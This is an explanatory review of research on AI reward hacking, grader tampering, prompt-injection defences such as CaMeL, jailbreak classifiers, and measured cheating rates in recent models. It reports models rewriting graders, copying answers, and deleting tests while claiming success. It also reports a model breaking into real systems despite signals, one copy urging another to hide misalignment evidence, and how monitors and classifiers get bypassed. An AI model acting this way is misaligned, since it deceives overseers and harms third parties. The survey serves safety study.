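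Their theorem also shows only that an agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave. An agent may happen to take the first step of a hack because that step earns approval for some other reason, and then find that the next step earns immediate reward. A model may also pursue a reward hack because of a character it learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the first problem in an appendix titled "No Guarantees".

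The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model learned to sway that copy with its tone, and nationality influenced decisions again.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. For example, MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo the move that no expert expected. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval correctly measures the future value of each action, so a perfect overseer would avoid this problem. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still detect and fix reward hacks in them.

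Heath tested approval from a learned model. Two simple classifiers estimated whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Training was also hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and most results came from single runs.

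### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

MONA relies on the overseer's approval, so an agent that can alter this feedback within one step still has a reason to do so. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this problem in which the agent independently draws two actions from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then changes the probability only of the action it asked about.

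Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press the button.

Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and presses the button half of the time. The average scores are:

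- **Questions about working:** 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6
- **Questions about the button:** 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

The button raises both scores equally, so working still scores 1 higher however often the agent presses it. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action, training on average changes the policy exactly as it would have without tampering.

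They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback depended on the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw. Some of the results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
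| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, even agents that gained nothing by moving the blocks sometimes disturbed them, which helps explain why tampering did not fall to zero. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to those agents' level, but a second version, based on a different learning algorithm, reduced it only to 12%. Each result averages two training runs.

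The detector caught all tampering in tests on an earlier agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof fails if an action improves only its own score. Suppose the button adds 10 to the score for pressing the button and nothing to the score for working. If the agent presses it half of the time, questions about pressing it score 5 on average and questions about working score 1, so training favours the button. But working still scores higher if the agent presses the button less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may work beyond their proof if such actions are rare enough. They also assume that the supervisor can accurately judge actions that the agent never carries out.

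Language models can learn to tamper with their feedback too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of attempts, although nobody had trained them to do so. Neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training in harmlessness eliminated the tampering.

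### Keeping the grader out of reach

Developers can also put the grader where the agent cannot change it. SWE-bench restores the original test files before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing them.

This doesn't stop the agent's program from interfering when the tests run, for example by exiting early with a success signal. A safer grader runs the program separately, sends it inputs, receives its outputs as plain text, and compares them with the expected outputs where the program cannot reach. Exiting early then fails too. Hard-coded answers still pass if the agent knows or can guess the expected outputs.

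The argument holds only if developers have protected everything that can affect the score. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, lists further openings, including answer files left in the environment, system libraries, and the tools that build programs from source code. Agents have hours to look for such openings, and several attempted exploits took more than 30 steps. Even so, they used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned any reward. This is good evidence that the graders were well protected, at least against agents that had not trained on them.

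Access limits have not removed all reward hacking from large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a pair of language models whose developers restricted access and used an agent to search for hackable environments before training. The developers still detected hacking in up to 2% of attempts during training, and set the reward for those attempts to zero.

### Proof checkers as graders

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If a model earns reward only when the kernel accepts its proof, a false proof earns nothing, however convincing it looks to a person or an AI judge.

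The grader has to supply the theorem, because a model that could edit it might prove an easier one. The grader must also reject proofs that add assumptions or contain Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The kernel could also have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and a second, independently written checker can provide further protection.

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the theorem as written, not whether the theorem expresses what somebody meant. Suppose a developer wants a verified program for sorting lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

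Lean's conventions can cause similar mistakes. Subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. If the mistake makes a theorem easier, a model can earn full reward with a valid proof of the wrong statement. Reinforcement learning would favour such theorems, just as it favours weak tests.

Proof checkers are most useful when the goal is easy to state precisely. Many mathematical conjectures fit in a few lines that experts can check, even when the proof is very long. A complete specification of a pleasant website or a helpful conversation would be much harder to write, and errors in it would be harder to notice.

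### Separating commands from data

Software security provides older examples of removing a whole class of failure. Many websites build database commands from text that visitors type. If a site pastes a visitor's name directly into a command, an attacker can type a "name" containing further commands, and the database will run them. This is called SQL injection. Programmers once relied heavily on filtering out dangerous characters, but attackers kept finding ways around the filters.

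A parameterised query sends the command to the database first, with a gap where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats anything in the gap as data. The programmer doesn't need to recognise an attack. The protection disappears if a programmer goes back to pasting text into commands. Parameterised queries also don't stop a visitor from requesting another customer's records with an ordinary query if the site never checks who is asking.

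Memory-safe programming languages remove a different class of failure. In a language such as C, a program can accidentally write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can use this to take control of the program. Languages such as Java and the safe part of Rust prevent such writes. Programs in these languages can still have faulty password checks, and Rust lets programmers switch off some protections in marked sections of code.

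CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies similar ideas to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the latest invoice to their accountant, and the invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to send every invoice to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the latest invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the email.
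2. A second model reads untrusted material when the program needs information from it, such as the total on the invoice. This model cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a security policy, such as a rule that an address found inside an invoice may not receive private files.

The hidden text might fool the second model, but it cannot add a step to the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still cause private data to be sent in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL also checks where the data came from. CaMeL works without changing the model, so companies can use it with models they cannot retrain.

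CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true. The hidden text could make the second model report the wrong total, and the program would pass it on. The policies may also be too loose, or so strict that they block useful work. Some requests blur the boundary between instructions and data. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the email's author is effectively giving the instructions.

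The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies as another weakness. Features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a secret number is above 100, anyone who sees the error learns that the number is above 100.

### What do these designs have in common?

| Design | What no longer works | Main assumptions | What remains possible |
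|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Profiting from progress bonuses | Final states have zero potential | Gaming the original reward |
| MONA | Earning reward by setting up a later hack | Approval ignores outcomes, and steps are small enough to judge | Hacks within one step |
| Decoupled approval | Earning reward by raising all feedback equally | Supervisors judge accurately | Tampering that favours itself |
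| Protected tests | Raising a score by editing the tests | The agent cannot alter anything else that affects the score | Hard-coding |
| Proof checker | Earning reward with an invalid proof | The checker is sound and the theorem is fixed | Proving a badly stated theorem |
| CaMeL | Adding actions through injected text | The interpreter and policies are correct | False data and misuse by the user |

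None of these designs depends on detecting individual attempts to cheat. Progress bonuses cancel even if nobody notices an agent riding in circles, and Lean rejects a false proof regardless of why the model wrote it. An agent therefore gains nothing by disguising an attempt, whereas one trained against a monitor can get more reward by fooling it. These guarantees can thus hold under long training, as long as their assumptions do.

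Developers can also use the assumptions to decide where to look for the failures that remain. A team that uses Lean can spend less time checking proofs and more time checking theorem statements. But developers can't tell how much total cheating will fall just because they have removed one class of failure. If most of an agent's cheating consists of hard-coding answers, protecting the test files will make little difference.

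Many failures have no boundary that a designer could enforce in this way. A programmer knows in advance which part of a database query is the command and which is the customer's name. But a chatbot receives honest requests and jailbreaks through the same text box, from the person whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Flattery is similar, because training rewards false and deserved compliments through the same ratings.

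## Are the newest models cheating less, or cheating differently?

Developers cannot design away most kinds of cheating, so they also need to know how often released models still cheat. METR's June 2025 report, which described how o3 rewrote its graders, also tested whether it helped to ask the model not to. METR added different requests to the prompt for a task on which o3 usually cheated. Rogero reprints the results:

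| Request added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each wording was run 20 times, so the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs, too few to rank the requests. But none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

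### Measurements from late 2025 to August 2026

Two benchmarks from late 2025 show different trends. For ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions fails, so a pass is a sign of cheating. According to Rogero, stronger models generally cheated more on it, but Claude models were an exception. On EvilGenie, where most problems had sound tests, Gabor and colleagues found less hacking in successive Claude reasoning models.

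The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), which covers February and March, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. On BrowseComp, a web research test with more than a thousand questions, Anthropic found only 18 runs in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key. It succeeded in two of them.

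SpecBench, also from May 2026, gives coding agents visible tests and hides others that combine several features, as a real user would. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far an agent satisfied the visible tests without building what the specification described. Rogero notes that stronger models did better on this measure.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, studied how often agents look up the public fixes for the old bugs in SWE-bench and its variants. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a June 2026 audit in which an AI agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. Opus found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word in 57% of the attempts, and searched the project's stored history for it in 9%.

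Cursor then removed the project history and limited internet access to package downloads. The scores on SWE-bench Multilingual changed as follows, with each model at its highest listed setting:

| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
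| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose 15 points but the sealed score rose only 6, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to existing fixes. The GPT models showed no such growth.

On SWE-bench Pro, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. This drop understates how often the model looked up answers. The audit found that 63% of its successful attempts, worth about 55 points, used a known fix. Since its score fell by only 14 points, the model could probably have solved most of those bugs without looking up the fix. Cursor's own model had the largest drop on this benchmark, about 21 points, which the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

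In the same week, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with the runs in which Sol cheated:

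| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

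In a July cybersecurity study, UK AISI looked for attempts to go outside a task's scope or break an explicit rule. It used a language model to read the full record of each run, and tested this monitor on cheating that researchers had found by hand. Every frontier model in the study tried to cheat, according to The Decoder. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

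*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), another cybersecurity study, found that instructions now help more than they did on METR's task in 2025. It tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three different prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, 37% of passes involved it. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with stricter prompts, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test, so the stricter prompts partly replaced one kind of cheating with another. Four models cheated more when told not to, but this could be chance, since each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

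These studies all used benchmarks, but Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Zhang used a language model to check whether agents had made misleading claims of success or weakened monitoring or review without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set.

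In sessions from the public collection SWE-chat, severe cases of each kind appeared slightly less than 2% of the time. Misconduct counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. Severe cases were almost absent from Transluce's own sessions (0.0% and 0.1%). The difference may come from the users, the tasks or the models. Zhang warns against using this data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

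### Why do the studies disagree?

One reason a newer model may cheat less on a benchmark is that it can solve more of the tasks honestly. Suppose every model cheats on half of the tasks it cannot solve honestly and on no others. A model that can solve 50% of a benchmark then cheats on 25% of it, while a later model that can solve 90% cheats on only 5%. Both are equally likely to cheat when stuck, so on impossible tasks they would both cheat half of the time. This may help explain the more favourable trends on SpecBench and EvilGenie. It also fits the Reward Hacking Benchmark, where all 13 models cheated more on harder tasks.

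Difficulty cannot explain everything, however, because Opus 4.8 copied many fixes that it could probably have written itself. A stronger model may be better both at doing the work and at finding shortcuts, and which matters more depends on what the model can access. Skill at searching helps it cheat when the answer is on the web, but even a fairly weak model can write code to fit visible tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work harder to cheat on METR's task with hidden tests, because it first needed a way to find out what they contained.

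The studies also count different things. SpecBench's measure gets worse when an agent's software is incomplete, so a model can improve its result by programming better, without becoming more honest. Cursor's audit counts cases where an agent looks up a public fix, which many programmers would consider sensible at work, and Jain acknowledges that some evaluations should allow it. Zhang counts false reports to users, which don't necessarily raise any score. Most of these studies depend on a person or a language model to recognise cheating, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* warns that both can be unreliable.

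The prompt also affects how often models try to hack. Cursor saw more attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping. A developer could therefore lower its measured rate by changing the instructions, without changing the model.

### The newest models

The best evidence of a recent fall in cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat in ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file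 that another team was still using.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model took the same test, so these figures are easier to compare than results from different studies. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 suggests real improvement, although the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. METR's record rate for GPT models in June and Gray Swan's rate of about 1% in November don't establish that those models improved, because the two organizations used different tasks and definitions. The differences between companies also show that cheating is not yet low across the industry.

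An average over 25 scenarios can hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. For a user whose work resembles that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%.

Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whom may appear in its ranking. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a public ranking still gives developers a reason to train on similar scenarios. That training could make models more honest in general, or honest mainly in situations that resemble Gray Swan's tests.

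A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may also not hold in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

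The effect carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Developers increasingly run agents in large groups, and testing single agents would miss this spread.

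### What could a lower rate mean?

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect and report such behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. There is some evidence to support this worry. In one of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, one copy of the model tried to get another to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Without such evidence, the same argument would make any improvement look suspicious.

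In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them without writing it down.

A model could also cheat less because it has learned what graders reward. Such reward-seeking can produce good behaviour as long as the grader rewards it. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

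Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this tendency at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They could not simply tell a model what its grader wanted, because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. Instead, they trained the model on synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks that treated the claim as an established fact. One version of the experiment used list comprehensions, a compact alternative to an ordinary loop in the Python programming language:

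1. One copy of the model learns that graders reward list comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers measure how often each uses list comprehensions instead of loops.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies is important because a single copy might use more comprehensions just because it had read about them or inferred that users liked them too. Both copies read about the same features, so familiarity should affect them about equally.

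Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the researchers set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, without a grader, the gaps stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

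They found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or completing the task at any cost, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on that belief.

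The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Training GPT-OSS 120B to reward hack raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a Kimi model that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. When the researchers trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please on short programming tasks.

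This is strong evidence that capability training can increase reward-seeking, but it comes mainly from one run of an older model, before safety training. It does not show that GPT-6.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 behaves well only to please graders, but it does show why a low cheating rate cannot rule that out. A model that aims to do the task properly and one that expects a grader to punish cheating can behave identically in a test but differently when no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues add that further training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes graders reward.

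Anthropic has seen related signs in Claude. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report published with the model). A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, that model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behaviour. Neither result measures reward-seeking directly, since a model can think about a grader and still ignore what it rewards.

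### When audits give no warning

Developers audit models before release partly to find misbehaviour that ordinary benchmarks miss. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems show that these audits can fail. Anthropic writes that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most worrying incident. It was asked to find a secret on a fictional target machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

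In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as a sign of what the model believed, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

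The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added such tests. In a simulated copy of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a large reduction in a failure that Anthropic now knows about. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to real systems.

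In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught behaviour like that in the original incidents. A separate set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as not real. A developer that relied only on those monitors could therefore have recorded no failure during a real attack.

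The incidents seem to have been rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. However, an earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four, and the larger search would not have found misconduct that did not involve the internet.

### Can automated research keep up?

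If AI can find and repair failures quickly, developers may be able to respond to new ones as they appear. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model, tested it and tried again.

Anthropic measured success by the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed. If a model scores 60 on a benchmark and 100 is perfect, raising the score to 94 closes 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85% of the gap. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap for the ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, without reducing the capabilities that Anthropic measured.

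For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored Claude because it could test and revise its methods, making more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results.

Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method needed only about 2,000 training examples, so fixing known failures may soon take little time and data.

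A monitor found that the automated researchers also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, or 2.4%. Claude's known ways of cheating in this kind of work include taking test answers from a remote server and reporting only favourable results. Anthropic believes it caught most cases because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. If later models stop doing so, a developer could mistake a faked improvement for a real one.

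Good benchmark results also can't show that a method fixes failures that no benchmark measures. And Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Capability training increased reward-seeking in o3, so a developer who fixes a model and then trains it further could bring the failure back.

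## Do defences eliminate jailbreaks, or make them rarer and costlier?

Because people keep looking for jailbreaks after a model's release, developers usually combine several layers of defence:

- **Refusal training** teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- **Adversarial training** uses known attacks. Testers look for prompts that get past the model, developers train it to refuse those prompts too, and the testers try again.
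- **Classifiers** are separate models that check what the user sends and what the main model writes. They can block an answer even when a jailbreak has defeated the main model's training.

Training against known attacks works best on prompts that resemble them. It can still help, and jailbreaks were among the ten kinds of failure that Anthropic's automated researchers reduced. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers helped far more than refusal training. The paper took a sample of prompts that people had written to break a protected version of Claude and tried them on other versions. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on a model with refusal training. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had changed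 the meaning of their question to get it past the classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

These classifiers take their name from a written list of rules, or constitution, that sets out which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic trained the classifiers in three steps:

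1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category in the constitution.
2. Anthropic varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Two classifiers learned to tell forbidden text from permitted text, with ordinary harmless requests mixed in to limit false alarms.

The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

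Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. It focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone with a 60% chance of getting good advice on each of ten independent steps has a 0.6% chance of getting good advice on all ten.

Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None of their methods got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The best attempts mostly exploited the grading, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected facts. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

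An improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It was also much more usable than the earlier version, increasing refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the work, reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had a nearly universal one. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because a grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

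Defences that look nearly perfect on a fixed set of attacks often fail against people who adapt. Attackers usually develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues also built the next version of the system. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request, which exposes harmful answers that look innocent on their own. To save computing, a probe first reads the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

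The table compares four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions, and a flaw counted as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. Computing costs are relative to the earlier design.

| Design | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design (separate input and output checks) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
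| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the final system may not be more robust than the two middle designs. If it had their flaw rate, testers would find 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

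Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours. None of them found a way to get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

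A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two methods that worked against the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues are concerned about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

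### What evaluators find in recent models

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as ten minutes for one model and seven hours for the other. Yet every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

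Models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. Safeguards can also protect against some harms much better than others. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

Government testers have continued to get past stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that the two institutes found in its systems. In one case, an automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the UK team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

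Tests by different organisations are hard to compare, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks on four models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They combined publicly known techniques, first at random and then with expert guidance. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The results from July 2026 were:

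| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

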